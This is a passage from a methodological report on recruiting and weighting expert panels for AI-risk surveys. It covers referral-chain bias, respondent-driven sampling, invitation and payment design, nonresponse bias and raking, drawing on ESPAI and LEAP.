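Setting x′ equal to x gives the limit, b / (b + 1 − a). With a at 0.8 and b at 0.1, the limit is 0.1 / 0.3, or 33%, regardless of the share among the seeds. Each wave multiplies the gap between the current share and the limit by a − b, which is 0.7 here. A chain that starts at 60% therefore takes eight waves to come within two percentage points of the limit.

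Over many waves, the ratio of As to Bs approaches the rate at which Bs name As divided by the rate at which As name Bs, so the group that names outsiders less often ends up larger. The formula doesn't include the field's true composition. If the field in the first row is really half A, the second wave nearly matches that share, and each later wave moves further from it.

In the model, everyone gives the same number of names, and invitees from both groups are equally likely to accept. If members of group B gave twice as many names as members of group A, the second wave in the first row would be 40% A instead of 52%. Unequal acceptance rates would distort the waves similarly.

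The seeds affect a small panel's makeup more than the limit does. If each wave is half the size of the last, as in the earlier example with four names per participant and 25% acceptance, half of all panelists are seeds. With the naming habits in the first row, the full panel would be 54% A even if the organiser kept asking for referrals indefinitely.

### Asking for agreement and disagreement

LEAP's organisers asked each person to suggest equal numbers of like-minded and opposed people. If A and B stand for opposing views and everyone follows the instruction, half of each person's suggestions are As. Both a and b are then 0.5, and half of the next wave are As, whatever the mix of As and Bs among the seeds.

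Half the people in the wave also hold view A, however common that view is in the field. If only one researcher in ten holds it, the wave has five times as many As as a representative sample would. This suits an organiser who wants to hear the best arguments on each side, but one who wants to report what the field thinks would have to weight the answers by the true shares, which would have to come from another source.

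McPherson and colleagues say that people tend to assume their friends agree with them, partly because friends don't discuss the subjects on which they differ. Some of the people a respondent lists as like-minded will therefore turn out to be opponents. If As counted colleagues with minor objections as opponents so often that 75% of their suggestions were As, while Bs followed the instruction, the share of As in successive waves would approach 67%. If both groups made this mistake equally often, the share would still approach 50%, but more slowly.

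Asking people directly for opponents probably brings up names they wouldn't otherwise mention. McPherson and colleagues note that when researchers ask people whether they have a friend of another race, people search their memories for one, so this method finds more such friendships than other methods do. That search is useful in recruitment, but it biases studies of friendship. For the same reason, an organiser can't use answers to LEAP's prompt to estimate how much panelists would mix if left to themselves.

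### Who works with whom in AI safety and ethics

There is little direct evidence on whom AI experts would recommend, but co-authorship gives some idea of how the field clusters. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the AI safety community, which focuses on controlling advanced systems and preventing catastrophes, and the AI ethics community, which focuses on present harms such as biased decisions.

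Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. Their network includes only the 4,564 authors who wrote at least two of these papers. Of those, 1,233 had papers that matched only safety keywords, 1,003 had papers that matched only ethics keywords, and 2,328 had a mixture.

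In one study, 83.1% of collaborations were within either the AI safety or the AI ethics community. The share was 73.5% among collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% among those involving an ethics researcher. Both shares are lower than the overall one because a collaboration between the communities lowers both but counts only once in the total.

These three percentages are consistent if the calculation either excludes authors with mixed work or assigns each of them to one side. If it excludes them, random pairing of the remaining authors would put about 51% of collaborations within one community. Most of the difference between 51% and 83.1% would then be what McPherson and colleagues call inbreeding homophily.

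But some of it comes from how Roytburg and Miller label people. They classify authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share papers. Two people who have written only with each other always get the same label, so their collaboration counts as within one community. To test whether the clustering could be due to chance, they shuffled the labels at random among the authors. Shuffling breaks the link between shared papers and shared labels, so the test can't measure how much of the 83.1% comes from that link. Leaving out the mixed authors would also remove many of the people most likely to work with both sides.

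In the network, 16.9% of pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. The division between the communities therefore reduced the number of pairs within reach by about a fifth. Even without the division, nearly four in five pairs would have been out of reach, so two or three waves of referrals between co-authors would not reach most of the field.

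A small group of well-connected authors supplies many of the links between the communities. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most collaborators, the share of collaborations that stayed within a single community rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. People who have published with both communities would make good seeds for referrals, though other organisers probably approach them too.

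Co-authorship is only a proxy for who would recommend whom. A researcher can recommend someone they have never met but whose papers they have read, and may know a rival's work better than a former co-author's. McPherson and colleagues report that homophily tends to be stronger between people who are connected in several ways, so referrals may well be more mixed than co-authorships. An organiser shouldn't use 83.1% as the value of a in the model.

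Clustering changes a panel's forecast only if the groups would answer differently. LEAP's four professional groups gave similar answers, so too many referrals within one profession would have distorted the forecast little. Too many referrals within a community that worries about AI could distort it much more. Murphy and colleagues partly guard against this by weighting on affiliation with effective altruism, among other traits, with a target of 15% affiliated.

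### Respondent-driven sampling

Researchers who study drug users, sex workers and other groups that don't appear on any list face the same problem. Heckathorn (1997), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, introduced a form of referral meant to be less biased. Gile and Handcock (2009), in a paper also called *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, explain how it works. The organisers start with a few members they already know, called seeds, and give each one a small, fixed number of coupons to pass on to other members. Anyone who brings a coupon to the survey centre can take part, and then receives coupons too. Participants typically earn money for answering and for each person they recruit. They also report how many members of the group they know.

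Limiting coupons keeps sociable people from recruiting too much of the sample, and many waves of recruitment weaken the influence of the seeds. Researchers need to know how many contacts each person has because people with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon.

To see how the correction works in the two-group example, suppose a field has 20 As, who know 20 people each, and 80 Bs, who know 10 people each, and that all acquaintance is mutual. The As have 400 contacts, and if 20% of those are Bs, there are 80 links between the groups. The Bs have 800 contacts, so the same 80 links make up 10% of theirs. These are the naming habits in the first row of the table, where a is 0.8 and b is 0.1. Referral would tend towards 33% As, although As are only 20% of the field.

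To correct this, the researchers weight each person by one divided by their number of contacts. In a sample that is one third A, the As have a total weight of 1/3 × 1/20, or 1/60, and the Bs have 2/3 × 1/10, or 4/60. The As therefore make up one fifth of the total weight, which is their true share.

Gile and Handcock describe a test on undergraduates at a large residential university, where researchers could compare the estimates with known facts. Participants recruited each other by email, as AI experts might, and 159 of about 13,000 students took part. Most of the confidence intervals included the true values, but there were signs that students didn't choose recruits at random from the people they knew.

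### Whether the method suits expert panels

Heckathorn designed the method for populations that have no sampling frame and whose members may face a threat if they admit to belonging. Most AI experts, who put their names on papers, meet neither condition. Salganik and Heckathorn use a broader definition that includes people who are merely hard to pick out from the general population, such as jazz musicians. Engineers at companies that don't credit their staff by name fit this definition better.

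The correction also depends on assumptions that expert panels are likely to break.

Respondent-driven sampling assumes that participants recruit at random from the people they know, whereas organisers of an expert panel ask for the most knowledgeable people. *Identification of Homophily and Preferential Recruitment in Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Crawford, Aronow and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between having similar contacts and preferring some contacts over others when recruiting. If a safety researcher names four other safety researchers, the organiser can't tell from the names alone whether the researcher knows no one else or passed over several sceptics.

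The arithmetic above works only if each person could have recruited the other. A doctoral student can name a Nobel laureate who has never heard of the student. The most famous people are therefore more likely to be named than their number of contacts suggests.

Gile and Handcock conclude from simulations that studies typically use too few waves of referral to remove the influence of the seeds. *Intimate Partner Violence and HIV Sexual Risk Behaviour*, a study of women who inject drugs in Indonesia, recruited 731 women from 20 seeds, and its longest chain ran to 11 waves. The sample's composition stabilized between the second and fifth waves, but five of the seeds still led to 54% of the women. An expert panel of 30 people with two rounds of referral is much too small to remove the seeds' influence.

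The usual correction assumes a population large enough that recruiting someone doesn't affect whom later participants can recruit. If 40 of the 100 people who understand both biosecurity and language models have already joined a panel, later participants will have fewer new names to offer. *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling* (2012) points out that this can also happen within one small, close group even when the population is large. *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (Gile, 2010) offers a correction that works better when the population size is known, but nobody knows how many AI risk experts there are.

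People given the same number of coupons can still recruit at different rates. *On the impossibility of constructing good population mean estimators* (2012) cites a study of HIV in St Petersburg where this happened. Similarly, senior researchers with little time might well suggest fewer people than junior ones.

Even when the assumptions hold, weighting by contacts can give one person far too much influence over a small panel. Suppose 19 panelists know 50 experts each and one knows only two. The 19 have a combined weight of 19/50, or 0.38, and the last has a weight of 1/2, so that person's answer gets 57% of the total weight. Contacts are also hard to report accurately, because people may disagree about who counts as an AI expert and what counts as knowing one.

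The correction can make estimates worse in larger samples too. *Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2012) simulated samples that broke the correction's assumptions and found that a plain average was often more accurate than the corrected estimate, including in networks with homophily. The choice of seeds also still matters in practice. *Understanding recruitment* compared two samples that started from differently chosen seeds. For four characteristics, the confidence intervals either didn't overlap or barely did. Sex workers tended to recruit other sex workers in one sample but not in the other, so a group's naming habits may not be constant.

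Organisers of small expert panels therefore shouldn't use respondent-driven sampling to claim that their results represent a field. The method could be worth trying in a survey of several hundred company engineers, for whom no good list exists. Coupons also suit people in confidential jobs, because a participant can pass on an invitation without telling the organisers who received it. The organisers would then have to screen people when they respond instead of before inviting them.

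### Checks on referral chains

Organisers can still borrow the method's record-keeping. For each suggestion, they should record who made it, the seed that began the chain, the wave, and whether the respondent expected agreement or disagreement. They should also record suggested people who were ineligible or declined, because a list of only those who joined can't separate whom respondents tend to name from who is willing to take part.

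This record lets them estimate a and b. Suppose As made 40 suggestions, 32 of which were As, and Bs made 30, 3 of which were As. The estimates are then 0.8 and 0.1, which give a limit of 33% A. *Response to Commentary*, a reply to criticism of a respondent-driven study, recommends checking whether the sample's composition is close to the limit. A panel that is 54% A is far from this limit, which suggests that the choice of seeds largely determined its composition.

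In a small panel, this is only a rough check. Three suggestions out of 30 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 27%. Even if *a* is exactly 0.8, the limit could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 57%. Suggestions from the same person also aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Organisers should also compare who joined in each wave and what they answered. The Indonesian study treated its sample as stable once new recruits no longer moved the cumulative proportions by more than 2%. That rule is too strict for a panel of 30, where one more person can move a proportion by about three percentage points. A steady change in one direction is more informative. If the median risk estimate is 3% among seeds, 6% in the next wave and 10% in the one after that, referrals are probably reaching increasingly worried people.

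In the last row of the table, nobody names anyone from the other group, and the composition stays at 60% A forever. An organiser who looked only at the totals might wrongly think that the panel had settled. Comparing chains that began with different seeds reveals the problem, because each chain contains only members of its seed's group. If the groups do name each other, the chains should become more alike with each wave.

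Recomputing the results without the referred members is harder to interpret in a small panel, because removing any few members could change the median. Suppose a panel of 24 has a median estimate of 5%, or 3% without its eight referred members. The organiser can remove eight members at random a thousand times and count how often the median moves by at least two percentage points. If that happens in 300 of the draws, the difference could easily be chance. If it happens in 10, the referred members probably hold different views from the rest.

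Even if removing the referred panelists barely changes the result, the panel may still be unbalanced, because the first members (the seeds) may share the bias of the people they suggested. If all the seeds came from one fellowship programme, removing everyone they referred would leave only that programme's members. The organiser would need to compare their answers with those of people recruited another way, for instance from an author list.

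## Sending invitations and replacing people who do not answer

Most invited experts never reply, however the organiser compiled the invitation list. Those who accept may do so for reasons that also affect their answers.

### What invitees consider

Survey researchers use leverage-saliency theory to explain why people accept or refuse requests to take part. The effect of each feature of a request, such as its topic or the payment, depends on its leverage, which is how strongly it pushes a particular person towards accepting or refusing, and its salience, which is how prominent it is in the request. If an invitation opens with "catastrophic risks from AI", a safety researcher may see a chance to be heard, while someone who finds the subject a distraction may delete the email. If it opens with the payment, both are more likely to consider whether $50 is worth a quarter of an hour. Interest in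 a topic is a problem because it often goes with particular opinions about the topic, which is probably less true of wanting $50, if it is true at all.

*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) describes a survey of the AI community whose organisers advertised it heavily through groups for women and minorities in AI. They thought that members who cared about the survey's purpose would be more likely to answer, so they offered ten $100 gift cards and ran prize games at NeurIPS to attract everyone else. They expected the prizes to also draw in early-career people and some who would skip most of the questions.

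Invitees may also reject a question's premise. Müller and Bostrom say that the people they polled from a philosophy conference were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. This group responded at a lower rate than people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence, and Müller and Bostrom think such differences in outlook affected the response rates. ESPAI asks people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist before asking about its effects, which could put off someone who thinks it impossible. On questions about dates, Grace and colleagues accepted "never" as an answer and recorded it as 100 million years. Organisers could say in the invitation that "never" and 0% are acceptable answers, so that sceptics have less reason to refuse.

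The sender seems to matter less, although the evidence is weak. In 2022, AI Impacts tried several combinations of logos on small batches of ESPAI invitations, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI. Every combination had a response rate of 8% to 9%. Rates varied more with the affiliations listed, but in no sensible pattern. This wasn't a careful experiment, since other parts of the invitation changed at the same time, and it couldn't show whether different logos attracted people with different opinions.

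Some invitees will look up who funds the survey. Open Philanthropy helped fund both ESPAI and LEAP. AI Impacts argues that it has little incentive to please funders because money for this kind of survey is easy to find. That is a reasonable reply to the suspicion that organisers slant their results, but invitees who distrust the funder may still refuse.

Anonymity matters most to people who could get into trouble for their answers. ESPAI's emails promised to anonymise the results. Company employees may also worry about revealing confidential information, and Murphy and colleagues mention that several LEAP panelists skip questions because they have inside knowledge. An invitation that lets panelists skip such questions could reassure people at AI companies.

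### ESPAI's payment trial

In 2023, ESPAI's organisers tested whether payment would increase participation. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that they put all 20,066 addresses in random order, then offered the first 1,003 people (5%) $50 and the next 1,003 nothing. The trial ran from 11 to 15 October, with one reminder. The organisers then offered $50 to everyone, including the unpaid group.

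Grace and colleagues say that the paid group had "substantially higher response rates", but neither they nor AI Impacts reports the two rates. The difference probably wasn't due to chance. If 8% of emails failed, as in the whole survey, each group had about 920 working addresses. With response rates near 10%, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about three percentage points.

The trial does not show how much payment raised the final response rate, because the organisers later offered the reward to the unpaid group too. Some people may have answered sooner because of the money but would eventually have answered without it. Another organiser could learn more by keeping a small group unpaid until the survey closes.

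Payment can also change who answers. Fifty dollars is probably worth more to a doctoral student than to a senior engineer. According to ESPAI's invitation, people in some countries could only direct the money to charity. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect, which would show whether reluctant researchers give different answers.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) emailed people who had published in 2022 at leading machine-learning conferences, several of which ESPAI also used. The invitation offered $50, the same as ESPAI, and said only that the survey was related to AI. 6.2% of recipients took part, compared with 15% for ESPAI. The survey went out in May 2024, seven months after ESPAI, so more addresses may have gone out of use, and some recipients may have been tired of surveys about AI.

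### A deliberately vague invitation

ESPAI's invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, because Grace and colleagues didn't want people's opinions to affect whether they took part. But the emails included some of the organisers' names and affiliations, and links to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have found out more about the survey.

According to AI Impacts, people who opened the survey could see only three pages before they had to answer a question, and the third page was the first to mention human extinction. About 15% left without answering. Even if all of them left because they disliked the questions, which is unlikely, they would be few compared with the thousands who never opened the survey.

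Hiding the topic makes it harder for people to give informed consent. Some researchers don't want to contribute to this kind of work. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons, and 12 replied. Two said one reason was the effects they expected such research to have, such as building support for slowing AI down or drawing too much attention to long-term risks. Twelve voluntary answers are far too few to show how common these concerns are, but someone who has them could fairly object to learning the subject only after starting.

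A vague invitation seems acceptable for an anonymous survey that takes a median of 16 minutes and lets people skip all but one question. The organisers also announced the survey beforehand, invited questions and discussed concerns with researchers who replied. A good compromise would be to keep the email neutral and list the subjects, the funder and how the organisers will use the answers on the survey's first page. The organisers could then count how many people leave at that page.

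This approach makes little sense for a panel meant to supply expert knowledge. The invitation should describe the work fully, because the organisers want people with a strong interest in the subject, and because a biosecurity specialist may need an employer's permission before discussing weapons.

### A year of surveys

LEAP asks for a longer commitment of about 12 surveys a year. Murphy and colleagues tell panelists to expect each survey to take 30 to 40 minutes, and pay experts $2,000 for a full year, or $166.67 per survey. They also offer prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. The median expert took 44 minutes per survey, or almost nine hours over a year. The true figure is probably higher, because the timer stops when someone leaves the page to look something up.

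| Study and group | Time | Pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | 16 minutes, once | $50 | $188 |
| LEAP experts | 44 minutes, about 12 times a year | $2,000 a year | $227 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 90 minutes, about 12 times a year | $1,000 a year | $56 |
| Economic-effects study, experts | 8 hours, once | at least $500 | at least $63 |

Judging by these figures, pay doesn't seem to be the main factor in whether people participate. LEAP's superforecasters earn about a quarter as much per hour as its experts, yet they were far more likely to accept. The pay also attracted few careless experts. Murphy and colleagues removed only two for rushing through the surveys and writing almost nothing to explain their forecasts.

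An organiser of a long panel should state the total workload in the invitation, preferably based on times from a pilot. If people accept expecting half an hour a month and then need 44 minutes, some will probably leave, and the organiser will have to replace them.

### Second rounds

When too few people accept, most organisers invite more. LEAP's second round of invitations depended partly on how each institution had responded to the first. Murphy and colleagues invited another 20 people from each think tank with a response rate of 10% or less, and another 10 where the rate was above 10% and up to 20%. Where they had first invited the usual five staff, this meant 20 more if nobody had answered, 10 more if one person had, and none if two or more had.

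If one person in ten accepts at every think tank, 20 extra invitations bring in two panelists on average, and 10 bring in one. A think tank that started with no panelists or one will therefore tend to end up with two. This keeps think tanks from dropping out of the panel through bad luck. But if only one person in fifty accepts at a think tank, 20 more invitations will usually bring in nobody.

The economic-effects study used a smaller top-up for think tanks. It invited ten people from each, then five more where at most one had answered. It also invited more people from AI companies, with larger quotas for the companies it ranked highest. Because of clerical errors, it selected too many people from some companies, at worst 65 instead of 50.

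Second rounds of invitations can use up many names and yield few panelists. LEAP's industry list grew from 561 people to 1,640 and produced 57 panelists. The economic-effects study sent about 2,200 industry invitations, counting duplicates, and ended with fewer than 30 industry professionals in its sample, short of its target of 50.

### A full panel of willing people

Replacing people who do not answer can fill a panel without making it more representative of the field. Suppose half of a field is worried about AI, and 30% of the worried people accept an invitation but only 10% of the others do. An organiser who wants 40 panelists invites 100 people at random, gets 20, and invites another 100. The second round is likely to bring in the same mix as the first, so about 30 of the 40 panelists will be worried about AI.

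| Round | Worried people who accept | Others who accept | Panelists | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 invitations | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 20 | 75% |
| Second 100 invitations | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 20 | 75% |
| Total | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 | 75% |

If worried people put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% on average and the others put it at 2%, the field's average is 6%. The panel's average is 8% after both the first and second rounds, so the second round narrows the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to the field's average.

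An organiser who can see the relevant trait can do better. If the two groups were engineers and economists instead, and engineers were keener to take part, the second 100 invitations could all go to economists. Ten would accept, and the panel would have 15 of each. This wouldn't work for worry about AI, because nobody can look up how worried a stranger is. Even in the example, the added economists would still be those most willing to answer. LEAP's rule for think tanks has the same limitation, since it adds people from reluctant institutions but can't add the reluctant people.

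Reminders give the original invitees another chance to answer. In ESPAI's 2022 round, AI Impacts saw response rates rise from 8% or 9% to about 17% after several reminders. Reminders don't necessarily improve the mix of views. If they doubled both acceptance rates in the example, 75% of the panel would still be worried. But only 60 of the first 100 people would be missing instead of 80, so their answers could change the result less. Organisers should therefore finish sending reminders before they invite new people.

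### Rules for reserves

Replacing people who turn out to be ineligible is mostly harmless if it happens before invitations go out. Müller and Bostrom did this with the dead authors on their citation list, but did not replace the 71 people who didn't answer.

Organisers who plan to replace people who don't answer should draw up the reserve list and fix its order before sending any invitations. Otherwise, they may be tempted to fill gaps with people they know will say yes, whose opinions they may also know. For a random sample, they can shuffle the whole list once and work down it, as ESPAI did for the payment trial. If the panel needs several kinds of expertise, each kind should have its own shuffled list, so that, for example, a biologist is replaced by another biologist.

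Suppose an organiser wants 30 panelists and has 600 names in random order. The organiser invites the first 150 people, and 12 of them (8%) accept after all the reminders. At that rate, finding the other 18 will take about 225 more invitations, so the organiser invites the next 225 people on the list. Closing the panel as soon as the thirtieth person accepts would favour people who answer email quickly. It is better to wait for the deadline and, if too many have accepted, choose at random among those who accepted in the second batch.

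Random batches are also easier to compare. The economic-effects study invited a random half of the economists it had found through events, and later the other half. But it screened only the second half for eligibility before inviting them, so a difference between the halves could come from the screening.

Every invitee should get the same number of reminders, at the same intervals, and the same amount of time to reply. Even ESPAI fell slightly short of this, because Grace and colleagues sent people in the payment trial five reminders over 13 days and everyone else four over nine days. Telephoning only the famous invitees would be worse, because the panel would then include more of them for reasons unrelated to their willingness to take part.

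Organisers need to record each person's batch, whether they were an original or a replacement invitee, and how many reminders they received. Saeri and colleagues could track invitations for only two of their recruitment channels, so nobody can calculate a response rate for the other channels, which brought in 109 experts. The denominator of the response rate should include everyone invited in any round. In the example with 40 panelists, the organiser filled every place but had a response rate of 20%, so reporting only that the panel was full would leave out the 160 people who didn't join.

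## Measuring how declined invitations change the panel

If 160 of 200 invited people don't take part in a panel, its average can still match what all 200 would have given. Nonresponse bias arises only if people's willingness to take part is correlated with their answers. Many nonparticipants never refuse but just don't reply, some because they never saw the invitation, and their absence affects the panel the same way a refusal would.

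### A formula for the bias

Two facts about each person on the invitation list determine the bias in an average: the chance that they take part, p, called their response propensity, and the answer they would give, y. Each answer counts towards the panel's average in proportion to the chance that the person takes part. The panel's expected average is therefore roughly the average of p × y divided by the average of p. Subtracting the average answer of the whole list leaves

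bias = Cov(p, y) / p̄

Here p̄ is the average propensity. Cov(p, y) is the covariance of propensity and answer, which is the average of (p − p̄)(y − ȳ) over everyone on the list, where ȳ is the list's average answer. It is positive if people with high estimates are more likely to take part, negative if they are less likely, and zero if there is no such relationship.

Suppose 14% of an invitation list have ties to effective altruism and put the risk of some catastrophe at 20% on average, while the other 86% put it at 5%. The average for the whole list is 0.14 × 20 + 0.86 × 5 = 7.1%. If 14% of the people with ties accept and 5.9% of the others do, 7% accept overall, and people with ties make up 28% of the panel. The panel's average is then 0.28 × 20 + 0.72 × 5 = 9.2%, which is 2.1 percentage points higher than the list's. The formula gives the same bias, since the covariance of 14.7 divided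 by the average propensity of 7 is 2.1.

The table keeps these opinions and changes only the acceptance rates.

| Acceptance rate, people with ties | Acceptance rate, others | Overall response rate | Panel's average | Bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 7% | 7.1% | 0 |
| 14% | 5.9% | 7% | 9.2% | 2.1 |
| 84% | 35% | 42% | 9.2% | 2.1 |
| 100% | 65% | 70% | 8.0% | 0.9 |

The bias from declined invitations depends on how much more likely one group is to take part than another, so a panel can be unbiased at a response rate of 7% and biased at 70%. Multiplying everyone's probability of taking part by six would not change the bias. A high response rate does limit how large the bias can be, because nobody's probability can exceed 100%. A 7% rate sets no such limit, so the organiser needs other evidence to judge the bias.

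In the 2013 poll by Müller and Bostrom, the group with the highest response rate was also the most worried, and the group with the lowest was the least worried. Weighting each group by the number of people invited, instead of the number who answered, lowers the average probability of existential catastrophe from 18% to about 12%. This lower figure still assumes that the people in each group who didn't answer had the same views, on average, as those who did.

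### LEAP's invitees and respondents

Organisers seldom know how people who declined would have answered, but they can look up where those people work and how long they have been in the field. Murphy and colleagues did this for the initial list of LEAP invitees and compared the invitees with those who answered the first survey.

| Trait | Initial list | Respondents | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
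| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Work at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Live in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Have a postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Men | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |

Most differences between respondents and invitees were modest. Respondents were slightly younger and less experienced, and the most-cited computer scientists among them averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 among invitees. But the share of people with ties to effective altruism was twice as high among respondents, and the share of staff from top labs was less than half as high. With roughly 300 respondents, differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

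These shares imply how likely each group was to respond, relative to everyone else. For people with ties, the share among respondents divided by the share among invitees is 28/14, or 2. For people without ties, it is 72/86, or 0.84. Dividing 2 by 0.84 gives 2.4, so someone with ties was about 2.4 times as likely to respond as someone without. The same calculation for lab staff, (8/18) ÷ (92/82), shows that they were about 0.4 times as likely to respond as other invitees.

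Both figures are approximate because the invitees and the respondents come from slightly different lists. The 14% and 18% describe the first 1,773 names, while the respondents also include people whom the organisers added later. The relative response rate would be 1.6 instead of 2.4 if 20% of everyone they eventually invited had ties, and 3.5 if 10% did. The organisers also invited staff of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, but left them out when calculating the shares for the initial list. Any of them who responded and counted as having ties would have raised the share among respondents but not the share for the initial list.

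Murphy and colleagues define a tie to effective altruism very broadly. They count people who publicly endorse the movement or describe themselves as affiliated with or adjacent to it. They also count anyone who has received funding connected to the movement, or whose employer has, and anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or on global catastrophic or existential risks. A think-tank analyst who dislikes the movement would count if the think tank had once taken such a grant. The organisers wanted an upper bound, so the 28% figure doesn't mean that 28% of the panel are effective altruists.

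This breadth partly helps in measuring nonresponse, because it includes people with a professional interest in AI's dangers, and the main concern is that they are more eager to answer. A possible problem is that respondents had more opportunity to describe themselves as affiliated than people who never replied. If some of the 28% were counted as affiliated only because of what they told the organisers after joining, the real difference in response was smaller.

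Participation also varied by profession. The counts below cover the 280 panelists whom Murphy and colleagues traced to one of the four lists. The totals cover everyone on those lists, including people added later.

| List | People on the list | Took part | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
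| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

People on the policy list were three times as likely to take part as those on the industry list. Industry supplied 41% of the names but only 20% of these panelists. Because the four groups gave similar forecasts of AI progress, the covariance is close to zero despite this imbalance. Since the participation rate in industry was low, a bigger worry is that the 57 who took part may differ from their colleagues, for instance by working for companies that are more relaxed about staff discussing AI in public.

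People who leave a panel after joining raise a similar problem. Between LEAP's second and third surveys, the number of responses fell by 1.7% among economists, 4.7% among computer scientists, 5.3% in industry and 7.2% in policy. Each group lost only a few people, so the ranking could be due to chance. Unlike people who never joined, those who left had already answered at least one survey, so organisers can compare their forecasts with those of the people who stayed.

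### Correcting the shares by raking

If organisers know that one group is overrepresented, they can give its members less weight. In the invented example, people with ties are 28% of the panel but should be 14%, so each gets a weight of 14/28, or 0.5. The others are 72% but should be 86%, so each gets a weight of 86/72, or about 1.19. The weighted average is then 0.28 × 0.5 × 20% + 0.72 × 1.19 × 5%, or about 7.1%, the same as for the full list.

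When there are several traits, correcting one usually disturbs another. Raking therefore adjusts for each trait in turn and repeats the cycle until all of them match. Suppose that 28 of 100 respondents have ties and 8 are lab staff, the same shares as in LEAP, and that four people belong to both groups. The targets are 14 people with ties and 18 lab staff.

| Respondents | Number | After adjusting for ties | After adjusting for lab staff | After repeating | Final weight per person |
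|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, top lab | 4 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Ties, elsewhere | 24 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| No ties, top lab | 4 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| No ties, elsewhere | 68 | 81.2 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 1.1 |

After the adjustment for lab staff, the total for people with ties is 15.9 instead of 14, so the organiser has to adjust for ties again. Two more cycles bring both totals almost exactly to their targets.

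Each of the four lab employees without ties now counts as 3.3 people. If one of them changed an estimate from 5% to 50%, the panel's average would rise by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.45 without weights. Unequal weights also make the average less precise. The 100 respondents provide about as much precision as 76 with equal weights.

Murphy and colleagues weight LEAP's expert answers by raking on experience, age, effective altruism ties, gender, continent, education and employment at a top lab. They also give each of the four professions a quarter of the total weight, to reflect a judgment about whose views should count rather than to match the list. The weights miss some targets by small amounts that are unlikely to matter. The share with effective altruism ties ends up at 12% instead of 14%, and the share with a postgraduate degree rises from 77% to 79%, slightly further from its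 75% target.

The weights changed LEAP's results very little. For each forecast in the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues measured how far weighting moved the experts' median, in standard deviations of the unweighted forecasts. The typical shift was zero in each survey. The largest shifts were 0.38 standard deviations down and 0.28 up, and at least half of the shifts in every survey were between −0.09 and 0.01.

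This is good evidence that the surplus of people with ties didn't distort LEAP's median forecasts of AI progress. It is less reassuring for a risk elicitation, because these surveys took place before LEAP asked about catastrophes, a subject on which people with ties probably differ much more from everyone else. Medians also hide some of the effect. In the invented example, if everybody without ties answered exactly 5%, the median would be 5% with or without weights, even though weighting moves the average by 2.1 points. Murphy and colleagues also use unweighted answers when they test whether groups differ, so the weights don't correct for the surplus in those tests.

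Raking also can't correct for differences of opinion within a group. Suppose that half of the people without ties put the risk at 8% and half at 2%, which still averages 5%, and that those who say 8% are twice as likely to take part. The respondents without ties then average 6%. Weighting by ties lowers the panel's average from 9.9% to 8.0%, still above the true 7.1%. It corrects the share of people with ties, but people who say 8% are still overrepresented among those without ties.

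To fix this, organisers would have to weight on the opinion itself, but they don't know what the people who declined believe. Weighting can even make a result worse. Giving each of four lab employees a weight of 3.3 assumes that their views are similar to those of the colleagues who didn't respond. If those who answer are mostly people with unusual misgivings about their employer, weighting makes those misgivings count for even more in the result.

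### ESPAI's tests for participation bias

Grace and colleagues had far more invitees than LEAP, so they compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from the 2023 round. They used public information to make a best guess at each person's gender, region, citations, year of starting a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

Some of the reported differences are relative to non-respondents, and others are relative to everyone contacted. Converting both kinds to response rates makes them easier to compare with the overall rate of 15%.

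| Group | Reported difference | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | about 10% |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | about 10% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee | about 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee | about 13% |

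Company staff were less likely to answer than other invitees, as in LEAP. The figure for women is imprecise because women made up only about 10% of these samples. The true ratio could plausibly be from about 45% to 100%.

How much these gaps matter depends on whether the missing people would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues checked whether each trait was related to respondents' forecasts and found few significant relationships. The median probability of extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, compared with 59.0% of those with at least 1,000 citations, so inviting more highly cited people would hardly have changed the result. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but there were too few of them to affect the totals much.

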